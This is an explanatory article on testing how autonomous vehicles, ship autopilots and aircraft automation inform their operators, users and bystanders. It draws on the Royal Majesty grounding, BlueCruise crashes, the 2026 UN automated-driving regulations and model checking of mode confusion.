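# Testing how autonomous systems communicate with operators, users and bystanders

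## What has to be shown, and for whom

An autonomous system makes decisions without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars, ship autopilots, delivery robots, drones and software agents are all autonomous to some degree, and all work among people who need information from them, such as a driver who may have to take the wheel, a passenger, or a pedestrian at a crossing. Engineers test whether these machines sense, decide and act correctly. Tests of their communication measure whether the people around a machine have correct beliefs about it early enough to act on them. This work draws on software verification, human factors research (the study of how people perform with equipment) and accident investigation.

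### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, in 1997.

The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track and took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes out, the receiver's antenna cable came apart at a connection and the satellite data stopped. As the shipping line had configured it to do, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It gave a series of chirps that lasted one second in total. Its screen, about three inches high, displayed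 two small abbreviations, DR for dead reckoning and SOL for a missing satellite solution. The receiver also flagged its data to the autopilot as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm.

The installer had not connected an alarm to that switch. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the flag, because they expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the console's map kept showing the ship on its planned track while wind and sea pushed it west-southwest. When the ship struck the shoal at 22:25, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

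The cable had failed, but the electronics ran as their makers had built and configured them, and the crew was still misinformed. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several cues.

### Verification, validation and the people involved

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the right people and the right purpose. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for assuring robots and autonomous systems, defines validation more narrowly, as evaluating whether a specification is correct.

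The ship's receiver could have passed verification easily. Suppose the requirement had read: on loss of satellite data, sound a one-second alert and display DR. It did both. Validation would have had to ask whether an officer at the console, hours into a quiet watch, would learn that the positions no longer came from satellites. He would not. (Both kinds of result feed a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

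An operator has a duty to supervise, direct or take over from the system, on board or at a distance. The watch officers were operators. A user is anyone who uses the system's service, with or without such a duty, so the passengers were users too. A third party neither uses nor operates the system but may be harmed by what it does. Pedestrians and firefighters are the usual examples. Off Nantucket, the third parties were the crews of two fishing boats, who saw a cruise ship where large cruise ships do not normally go. One crew radioed the ship at 20:42, almost two hours before the grounding. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, since the caller gave a position some 17 miles from where the officer believed he was and conveyed no urgency.

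The interface is every channel that carries information between the system and a person: displays, sounds, motion, speech, text and controls. An external interface consists of the signals a vehicle or robot gives to people outside it.

Third parties make the requirements harder to write. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) count users, bystanders and regulators among the stakeholders that autonomy adds, and point out that what people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to state as a requirement.

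### How the duty changes with the degree of automation

What a person needs to know depends on what they still have to do. For driving, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides an established scale, which the US road safety regulator has adopted.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
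|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise, take over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Respond in time to a request to take over or to an evident vehicle failure; no need to supervise |
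| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, as a passenger |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a human driver could manage | Nothing, as a passenger |

The biggest change for communication is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, so they should still see a stopped car ahead if they get no message. A Level 3 user may look away, and then relies heavily on the signal that calls them back. SAE International calls that signal a "request to intervene" and the person a "fallback-ready user"; the shorter names are "takeover request" and "fallback user".

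The scale grades whichever feature is engaged, so a person's duties can change during a single trip, and they have to know which ones apply at any moment. Each level describes the role that the design expects the person to play. A driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. The level therefore determines what a tester must check, but it isn't evidence that people behave as the design expects.

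### From true state to timely action

A safe outcome depends on five things: the system's true state, the message it sends, and whether people notice the message, understand it and act in time. Any one of these can fail even when the others do not.

The true state comes first because a system can report only what it detects. The Royal Majesty's autopilot treated dead-reckoned positions as satellite positions. It had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions were essentially identical and the alarm did not sound, so a better display would not have helped. The evidence needed here comes from engineers who deliberately cause faults and compare what the system registers with what actually happened.

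A maker can also know about a limit of its system and not tell users. On the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford chose this limit because it feared false alarms and sudden, needless braking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the owner's manual did not mention it. The NTSB was investigating two crashes in which these cars hit stopped vehicles and three people died. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to list every state and limit of the system and look for a message about each, both on the screen and in the manual.

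People can understand a signal and still fail to notice it. All the ship's watch officers knew what SOL and DR meant and had seen them before. They apparently read their hourly coordinates off the same small screen that displayed the two abbreviations, yet none of them noticed. A written exam would not have revealed this problem. Testing whether people notice a signal requires observing them at work, preferably through a long, uneventful stretch.

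Understanding is harder to observe. The lookouts told the second officer about red lights and later about blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. His acknowledgement did not show whether he had failed to understand the reports or had dismissed them, which is a reason to distrust any test that counts pressing an "OK" button as comprehension. People also need to understand in time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an invented air traffic control assistant whose advice on landing order may be incomprehensible or may take the controller too long to follow. The direct test is to stop people in mid-task, ask what the system is doing and what it will do next, and compare their answers with the system's log.

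The ship's master eventually understood. He felt the ship heel, ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He checked the position in the chart room and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. A test can detect this kind of failure only if it times the whole sequence, from message to completed action.

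The probabilities of the links holding also multiply. If each of the five links held 99 times in 100, given that the one before it had held, the whole chain would hold about 95 times in 100 (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). At 95 times in 100 each, it would hold about 77 times in 100. These numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to real systems, and a good result on one link cannot replace a missing result on another.

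### One takeover request, link by link

In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 highway feature needs clearly visible lane lines. It gets through a short stretch of faded markings by using other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead. When the lines later fade for longer, the system issues a takeover request.

For that to happen, the system has to recognise that it cannot bridge this gap as it did the last one, and send the request early enough. The definition of Level 3 calls for "sufficient time" but does not specify a number of seconds. The fallback user, who had no duty to supervise and may have been reading, then has to notice the signal. SAE International assumes that this person is "receptive", meaning able to reliably focus their attention in response to a stimulus, but this assumption needs to be tested for any real product.

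Next, the user has to understand that the signal is a demand. They might not, because a Level 4 car may also prompt the person in the driver's seat to resume driving, and that person is free to ignore the prompt. Someone who uses both kinds of car could confuse the two. Finally, the user has to take control and either drive on or bring the car to a safe stop before the time budget runs out. The time budget is the time between the takeover request and when control must have passed to the user. If the user does nothing, the car may take a last-resort action, such as stopping in its lane.

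Suppose a user has ten seconds to take over, and needs three to look up, three to grasp the situation and three to take control. The handover works with a second to spare. If the system recognises the missing lines two seconds later, the user has only eight seconds and fails, despite performing identically. A study that measured only the user's performance would score both cases the same.

Sometimes the fallback user has to take over without a request from the system. When a front tyre bursts, for example, the user is supposed to feel the car pull to one side and act on that alone.

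### Mode, limits, intention and need

Systems have to communicate different kinds of information, and each kind needs a different test. One kind is the system's current mode. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, displays one icon when the driver may let go of the wheel and another when hands must stay on it, and a tester can check the icon against the log at every moment.

People have to know a system's limits before they encounter them, since a driver approaching a stopped car at 75 mph has no time to learn how cruise control works. Tests should therefore measure what people know before they set off and whether they still know it months later.

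Intention is what the system will do next. It probably matters most to third parties, such as a pedestrian who wants to know whether a car is going to stop. A true statement of intention can become false when the plan changes, so tests have to include changes of plan. A demand is what the system needs from the person, and it succeeds only if the person acts.

The console map on the Royal Majesty clearly showed the ship's intended track but gave no sign that the mode had changed. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display" and thought the convincing picture was part of the problem.

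### Mode confusion, over-reliance and calibrated trust

Mode confusion means that a person is wrong about what the system is doing. The officers believed they had satellite positions, but the positions came from dead reckoning.

Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability justifies, usually by checking it too little. It can happen even when the person knows which mode the system is in. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Mach-E in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, between longer glances at the centre screen. The car's driver-monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high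 confidence, and gave no alert. It was set to detect five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the timer. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction stemming from over-reliance, and separately faulted the monitoring. The driver's quick responses to the hands-on-wheel alerts did not indicate whether he was watching the road.

Misuse is use that the designer did not intend. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, a driver impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone drove through a 45 mph work zone at about 72 mph. The NTSB cited both misuse and over-reliance, but also faulted Ford for a design that allowed such a speed there. Designers can often block a misuse they can foresee, so an inquiry should not end once it finds that the driver misused the system.

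People can also make the opposite error, called disuse, and ignore a system that would help them. Larwood and colleagues trace both errors to the same defect, incomprehensible advice. A controller who keeps receiving it may stop reading it or start following it blindly.

Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a system, *t(s)*, follows the system's reliability, *r(s)*, from one situation *s* to the next. A match on average is not enough. A driver might judge adaptive cruise control about right overall and still be badly wrong about how it handles stationary cars at 70 mph. Ordinary experience does little to correct this, because it consists mostly of situations the system handles well. The ship's GPS had been dependable for three and a half years, and the NTSB suggested that this record may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position. They had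 one on board, a land-based radio system called Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the grounding site. A questionnaire about how much people trust a system measures something like the average of *t(s)*. Researchers can measure the reliance that causes accidents by putting people in situations where the system is weak and seeing whether they check it.

### What tests of sensors and software leave open

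Tests of sensors and software can establish that a system detects its own state and sends the right message, but not that a person will notice or understand it. Leahy and colleagues, who confine themselves to verification, use the example of a rule to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian, and divide it into what the system perceives, decides and executes. A car could get all of that right and still leave the pedestrian unsure whether it was going to stop. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules for automated driving, with common safety requirements and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a shared method for validating vehicles. The international motoring federation, the FIA, commented in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that showing a vehicle can perform the driving task does not ensure that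 an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely. Engineering analysis can still find many design problems. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, which works out what follows when each part fails, would probably have exposed the mismatch between the ship's receiver and its autopilot. Investigators tested the SOL and DR messages after the grounding, and both worked properly. But no bench test of the receiver could have settled whether a tired or bored officer would notice two small abbreviations in another room.

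## Write requirements that can be tested

A specification for an automated car might contain the sentence "The user shall be clearly informed of the system's status." No car could be shown to fail this requirement, because it doesn't specify which user, which status, how soon or what counts as "clearly". Each tester has to decide these details, and different testers will decide them differently. The passive verb also leaves out which part of the car must inform the user.

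A testable requirement needs a measure that a tester can record, a threshold that separates a pass from a fail, and a test that sets the conditions for the measurement. A requirement can have all three and still be wrong, as "Sound a one-second alert and display DR" was for the Royal Majesty. So most of the work is finding out who needs to know what, and how they could be harmed without that information, before anyone sets a threshold.

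### List the people and their duties

A car might have a Level 2 feature for ordinary roads and a Level 3 feature for motorways. The person behind the wheel drives when both features are off, supervises at Level 2 and is a fallback user at Level 3. Each of these roles needs its own entry in the list because each requires different information. The list also needs entries for passengers, pedestrians, other drivers, firefighters who have to make the car safe after a crash, and any remote staff who can help the car.

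Designers should write down what they assume each person already knows. Someone who borrows the car has probably not read the manual, and the manual may not mention the relevant limit, as in the Mach-E case.

### Look for hazards in the interaction

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge*, the University of York guidance that includes the glossary quoted earlier, places human-machine interaction under identifying hazardous behaviour, which comes before verifying requirements. This order makes sense because the hazards determine which requirements are worth testing.

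One way to search is to ask, for each message, what happens if it is missing, false or late, or stops too soon. If a takeover request is missing, the car drives past the last usable lane line while its user is reading. If false requests are frequent enough, the user learns to ignore real ones. If the request stops too soon, like the ship's one-second chirp, anyone distracted while it sounds will miss it. The analyst then asks how a person could misunderstand a message that is delivered correctly. For example, a user might mistake the takeover request for the optional prompt of a Level 4 car.

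Information also flows from the person to the car, which analysts can easily forget. The car's software uses a camera and steering-wheel sensors to infer whether the user is ready to drive, and the inference can be wrong. For example, a user might bend down for a dropped phone and hold the wheel for balance. If the software treats hand contact as a takeover, the car stops steering while the user is looking at the floor. This hazard leads to a negative requirement: the car shall not hand over control based on hand contact alone.

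### Enumerate the modes and the changes of mode

A hazard analysis covers only what the analysts think of. Naujoks and colleagues devised a more mechanical method for car interfaces. The analyst lists every steady mode, in which the car stays at one SAE level, and every possible change from one level to another. Each is a use case the interface must handle. With *n* levels there are *n* steady modes and *n*(*n* − 1) changes, so *n*² use cases in all.

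The example car has three modes, so its table has nine entries. Each entry gives what the person behind the wheel must believe, with the steady modes on the diagonal.

| From / to | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | I am driving | The car steers and controls speed, and I must watch the road | The car is driving; I may look away but must answer a request |
| **Level 2** | The help has ended and I must steer now | I am still supervising | I may stop watching from this moment, not earlier |
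| **Level 3** | I must drive from this moment | The car still steers, but I must watch the road again | The car is still driving |

Researchers have concentrated on the bottom-left cell, the takeover from Level 3 to manual driving. The drop from Level 3 to Level 2, in the cell beside it, may well be worse. The car keeps steering and holding its speed, so the user feels no difference when they become responsible for watching the road.

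The grid needs refining before use. Either the user or the system can start a change, and the two cases need different messages, so the six changes become twelve. Designers can strike out any change their car cannot make. Each remaining use case then splits into test cases. For example, a request caused by faded lane lines may look different on the screen from one caused by an approaching exit, and if so, both need testing.

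SAE levels can also be too coarse. A Level 2 feature may allow hands-free driving below a certain speed and require hands on the wheel above it. The driver's duty changes within that level, so the analyst should count two modes, which expands the grid from nine entries to sixteen.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, set out a minimum for what an interface must show in its voluntary guidance of 2017. An automated driving system should be capable of informing the person that it is:

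1. functioning properly;
2. engaged;
3. unavailable for use;
4. experiencing a malfunction;
5. requesting that the person take control.

Comparing these five states with the grid quickly shows which messages are missing. If a car has a light for "engaged" but none for "unavailable", a user who presses the button on the wrong road has to guess why nothing happened. Experts can also base an inspection checklist on the five states. But under the guidance, the system need only be capable of informing people, so a three-inch screen in another room would arguably be enough. The five states also omit the system's limits and intentions.

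NHTSA has begun to revise its guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes and summarises papers on vehicle regulation, reports that the agency asked for comments on 31 July 2026 and lists the human-machine interface among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### From a vague sentence to a measurable one

This example uses the bottom-left cell of the grid and the hazard that a user who is reading fails to respond when the lane lines fade. A vague requirement would be "The user shall be clearly informed that they must take over."

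This person must know that the car is about to stop driving itself and that they have to take over. The deadlines come from the ten-second handover described earlier. The table gives a requirement for each link in the chain from true state to action, and its last row covers the user who does nothing. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Link | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True state | The system starts the request at least 10 s before control must have passed | Remove lane markings in simulation and on a track, and compare the log with the position of the last usable line |
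| Message | A visual signal and a sound begin within 0.2 s of the trigger and last until the user has control or the car begins its own stop | Record the signals in the car |
| Noticing | The user looks up within 3 s | Film users who have been reading for 20 minutes |
| Understanding | By 6 s the user knows that they must drive | Freeze the simulator at 6 s and ask who has to drive next |
| Action | By 9 s the user has their eyes on the road and is steering the car within its lane | Time the user from the start of the request |
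| No response | By 10 s the car begins its own safe stop | Have a tester ignore the request |

Freezing the simulator makes later measurements in that run unreliable, so the tester needs separate runs for understanding and for action. The tester also shouldn't tell participants that a takeover request is coming, because a person who expects one will look up sooner.

The rows about people still don't state what share of users must succeed. Suppose the required share is 95 percent. If the true share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen users all succeed is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95, this chance first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). So if all 59 users in a test succeed, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of such users would succeed. Supporting a share of 99 percent with the same confidence takes 299 users without a failure, about five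 times as many. The wording "users shall notice the request" doesn't specify a share, so a tester can't tell from it how many users to test.

### What the UN rules say about handing back control

Two United Nations regulations from 2026 apply requirements of this kind to automated vehicles worldwide. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States. The drafters aimed to give both regulations the same technical requirements.

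Each divides automated features into those that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that do not (ADSF-2). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, gives the basic rule for ADSF-1. The system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state such as a stop on the shoulder.

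The regulations call handing back control the "deactivation procedure", which either the user or the system can start. They call a user who is ready to take control "suitably engaged". According to amendment papers on GlobalAutoRegs, the criteria for this include looking at the area relevant to driving and being in contact with the steering wheel.

Both criteria improve on "clearly informed" because a tester can check them against a recording, but it is less certain that they measure readiness. In San Antonio, BlueCruise's hand and gaze checks both passed a driver who was barely looking at the road. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system and Regulation 185 does not cover it, but hands and gaze are weak evidence of readiness at any level. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, a statement by the European Transport Safety Council, raises the same doubt about the separate UN rules for assisted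 driving, whose main safeguard is that the driver stays "visually engaged".

### The legal status in December 2026

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, voted for both instruments in June 2026. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted by consensus on 24 June to enter GTR 26 in the treaty's global registry. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not create law in any country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin a national process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written reasons if it cannot.

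Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect the same day. UN News had reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with this timetable.

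The accompanying guidance and interpretation document explains how to apply both texts and what evidence to provide, without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for WP.29 to consider the document in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027.

### Why the rules contain few pass/fail tests

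GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, addressed WP.29 in March 2026. He or she said the drafts were distinctive because they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety management system is the maker's own organisation for finding and controlling hazards over the product's life, and the regulations subject it to audit. Tests still take place in simulation, on tracks and on roads, but they serve as evidence in the maker's safety case.

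For communication, the maker would in effect write its own version of the six-row table. It would argue in the safety case that ten seconds is enough and that its study included the right users. An authority would then examine the argument, and reports from the road would show whether it was correct.

There are good reasons to regulate this way. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the safety-case approach with a single "bright-line" performance metric. No single metric could cover both a motorway feature with a fallback user and a robotaxi without pedals. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) argues that neutral rules allow suppliers to support different functions and vehicle designs. CLEPA represents those suppliers, so it has an interest in neutral rules, but the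 steering-wheel criterion supports its case. The regulations are only months old, and five of the parties involved already want to replace wheel contact with a criterion that suits other kinds of controls.

If a test is fixed, makers may also design their systems just to pass it. The Mach-E's monitor had a five-second timer, so it would probably have passed a test in which the driver stared at the centre screen for six seconds, but it missed a driver who kept glancing up.

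One argument for fixed tests is that under a safety case, the maker chooses the measure, the threshold and the participants, and then argues that they were adequate. An authority with less expertise may find it hard to disagree. Two makers' results may also be impossible to compare, for example if one interrupted its users after 20 minutes of reading and the other after two.

Paragraph 7.3.2.14 calls for "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of that word for the guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The revised text encourages makers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many. It also removes references to user numbers and to statistical methods for assessing sample size, so a maker could describe its tests as sufficient whether it tested eight people or eighty.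 The proposal points out that scenarios vary with a feature's intended use, but the 59-user calculation applies to any feature.

### What the drafters left for later

The drafting group's paper of May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists remote assistance and external interfaces among the items that the original texts do not address. Requirements for communicating with staff who advise a car from a distance, and with pedestrians who need to know whether it will stop, therefore have to wait. A second list, of existing provisions that need improvement, includes deactivation and the transition from automated driving to driver assistance, which is the Level 3 to Level 2 cell of the grid.

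A successor group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, its terms of reference require draft proposals by January 2029. The group already has amendments to consider, which Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted for a meeting in October 2026. None of these amendments is yet part of either regulation.

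| Stage of the handover | What the October 2026 proposals would add |
|---|---|
| Too little time to hand over | An ADSF-1 feature goes straight to a mitigated risk condition |
| Advance notice | A message telling the user to prepare does not count as the start of the procedure |
| Start | The car suspends films and other activities that it offered only because it was driving |
| Warning | A visual signal plus sound or vibration continues to the end, and grows stronger if the user does not re-engage within an expected time |
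| Judging readiness | The user must be in a position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately; they may look at more than one relevant area |
| Transfer | The system gives up control gradually as the user takes it, and can take more back if the vehicle's response becomes unsafe |
| Time runs out | The system ends the procedure, goes to a mitigated risk condition and tells the user why; if the user started the handover, it may resume driving instead |

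For a tester, the row on advance notice may be the most important. According to the proposal, the existing text does not clearly define when a system-initiated procedure begins. Without an agreed start, nobody can measure a time budget. One maker could count from a gentle "prepare to drive" message and another from the first alarm, and both could report ten seconds.

Requiring the user to show an appropriate response would also go further than checking gaze and touch, because a distracted person is less likely to produce that behaviour by accident. But the proposals, at least as summarised, don't put a number on "within an expected time" or on how "promptly" the user must be told that the procedure has ended. Someone will still have to turn these phrases into testable criteria, as the six-row table did for "clearly informed".

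Another proposal concerns ADSF-2 features. Readers could take the current wording to mean that the system must begin handing over whenever a user asks, even one who is unfit to drive. The five sponsors want the system to begin only if it can assess the user as available to become the driver.

The UK found a more general problem in Regulation 185, where sections 6 and 7 contain requirements and section 8 contains the provisions for assessing them. In a paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the UK identifies requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. The UK asks whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it, simplify it, remove it or merge it into other sections. A second UK paper lists "unclear assessment pathways for user information requirements" among the defects to correct, so the mismatch extends to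 what makers must tell users.

A requirement without an assessment is still binding, and a manufacturer could cover it in the safety case. But two authorities may then demand different evidence for the same requirement, which defeats much of the purpose of a treaty on mutual recognition. The European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles are more clearly organized, with specifications in one annex and the way authorities assess them in another. This does not guarantee a test for every requirement, but it makes a missing test easier to find.

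Regulators could align section 8 by standardizing the test method, without prescribing a standard dashboard. They could require every maker of an ADSF-1 feature to stop a simulator at the same point after the first signal, ask at least 59 ordinary users who has to drive next, and publish the share who answered correctly. Each maker could still choose its own lights, sounds and words, and defend in its safety case whatever the common test doesn't capture.

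## Prove properties of the interaction by model checking

A test with 59 users can show how people respond to one kind of takeover request under one set of conditions. But many interface faults appear only when events happen in a particular order, and there are too many orders to test with people. If any of three events can happen at each of ten moments, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. Model checking uses a computer to search all of them in a simplified description of the system. Engineers routinely use it on hardware and communication protocols. To apply it to an interface, they often have to describe the person as well, which is much harder.

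### States, transitions and an exhaustive search

The analyst starts by choosing variables, each with a limited number of values. A state consists of one value for every variable, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to another. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, uses the example of a light with two switches. Each switch is up or down and the light is on or off, which makes eight combinations. If the light responds at once, and is on when exactly one switch is up and off otherwise, the system can reach only four of them.

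The analyst then writes a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The operator G means "in every state from now on", and F means "now or in some later state". For the light, the property could be G(light on ↔ exactly one switch up), where ↔ means "if and only if".

The model checker starts at the initial state, follows every transition, stores each new state and repeats this from each one until it finds no more. If a state or a loop of states breaks the property, the program prints the steps that led to it, which are called a counterexample. If nothing breaks the property, it holds for every sequence of events the model allows, however long.

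The review describes a check of this kind on an infusion pump, a device that feeds medicine into a patient's vein. Three messages on the top line of its screen meant that medicine was flowing. The property was G(pump infusing ↔ top line shows one of the three messages), and it failed. In the counterexample, someone pressed a function key while the pump was running, and the top line changed to a different message while medicine kept flowing. The analysis needed no model of the nurse, but without one it could not establish that a nurse would be confused.

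The main difficulty with the method is that the number of states multiplies with every added variable. Thirty variables with two values each have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Specialists call this the state explosion problem. They reduce it by storing states compactly and by leaving out detail, such as an aircraft's exact altitude when all that matters is whether the aircraft is near its target.

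### A car whose icon does not change

Suppose a car offers automated driving at Level 3 and assistance at Level 2, with an icon for each. The user presses a button to start automated driving. When the lane lines fade, the car drops to assistance without a sound. The programmer made the icon change when the user presses the button, but forgot to make the icon change when the car drops back.

The model has three variables: the car's mode, its icon and the user's belief about the mode. In each one-second step, the lane lines may fade, the user may press the button, or nothing may happen. The user also looks at the icon once per step and believes what it showed at the start of that step. A user who presses the button believes that automated driving has begun. The car starts in state 1, and the last three columns give the state that follows each event.

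| State | Mode | Icon | Belief | Nothing happens | Lines fade | User presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Automated | Automated | Automated | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Assistance | Automated | Automated | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In words, the property is "whenever the mode changes, the user's belief changes to match within *k* steps". A mismatch can begin only when the mode changes, so the analyst can write it as

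G(mode ≠ belief → F≤*k* (mode = belief)),

where F≤*k* means "at some point in the next *k* steps". The search produces this counterexample:

1. The car is in state 1, and the user presses the button.
2. The car is in state 2, and the lane lines fade.
3. The car is in state 3, nothing further happens, and it stays there.

The design fails for every value of *k*. The user looks at the icon every second, and each look confirms the wrong belief, so paying closer attention would not help.

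The fix is to make the icon copy the mode at every step. State 3 then becomes unreachable, and a new state replaces it.

| State | Mode | Icon | Belief | Nothing happens | Lines fade | User presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Automated | Automated | Automated | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Assistance | Assistance | Automated | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In state 4 the user's belief is wrong because they last saw the old icon. Every transition from state 4 leads to state 1 or 2, where the belief is correct, so the second check passes with *k* = 1.

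That result assumes the user looks at the icon every second, but a Level 3 user may be reading a book. If the analyst lets the user look or not look at each step, the model can stay in state 4 forever and the property fails again for every *k*, even though the icon is now correct. If the analyst assumes that the user looks at least once in every *n* steps, the property holds with *k* = *n*. The analyst could also add a sound at each drop and assume that the user looks at the icon in the next step. The check then passes with *k* = 1, but only an experiment can show whether people look up that fast.

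Real specifications contain many such gaps. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 52 transitions that violated at least one property about whether the system was communicating its internal state to the driver, and 23 for which the specification did not define what the system should do. Two companies could follow the same specification and build systems that behave differently, so a driver's experience with one would be a poor guide to the other.

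### An autopilot that climbs past its limit

The icon example follows a method from Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002). Rushby modeled the pilot's belief as a state machine, ran it alongside the autopilot's state machine and had a program search for any point where the two did not match.

His case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. The autopilot of the MD-88 airliner has a "capture" setting. When a pilot arms it, the aircraft should climb to the selected altitude and stop there. As the aircraft gets close, the autopilot changes to a levelling-off mode and disarms capture, because the new mode is now responsible for stopping the climb. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot leaves the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing limits the climb.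 One captain made this adjustment a tenth of a second after the automatic change, when the only indication that capture was off was a small window that had gone blank. He passed his assigned 5,000 feet, remarked "Oops, it didn't arm", and levelled off at about 5,500.

Rushby modelled a pilot who believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot switches it off. The search took 0.24 seconds and returned the captain's sequence, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets close and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

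Fixing the problem was harder than finding it. Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby checked that design and got a new counterexample, in which a pilot who selected "hold this altitude" on the way up would disarm capture without knowing it. He changed that, and a third check exposed another surprise: pressing the capture button a second time during levelling-off would disarm capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore the button in that phase, and the fourth check covered all seven reachable states without an error. Each check took a fraction of a second, whereas a team that tests only with pilots would have to bring them back after every repair and might well skip the new tests when the repair looks obvious.

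He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. The design failed in many ways until he added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. The pilot could still hold a wrong belief between actions, but was never wrong about the result of an action.

Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot, since he only wanted to explain the method. He suggested other comparisons that would need no new mathematics. An analyst could turn the instruction manual into a state machine and check it against the product, or check what pilots learned on one aircraft type against how another type behaves. A carmaker could do the same for someone who moves from a Level 4 car to a Level 3 car.

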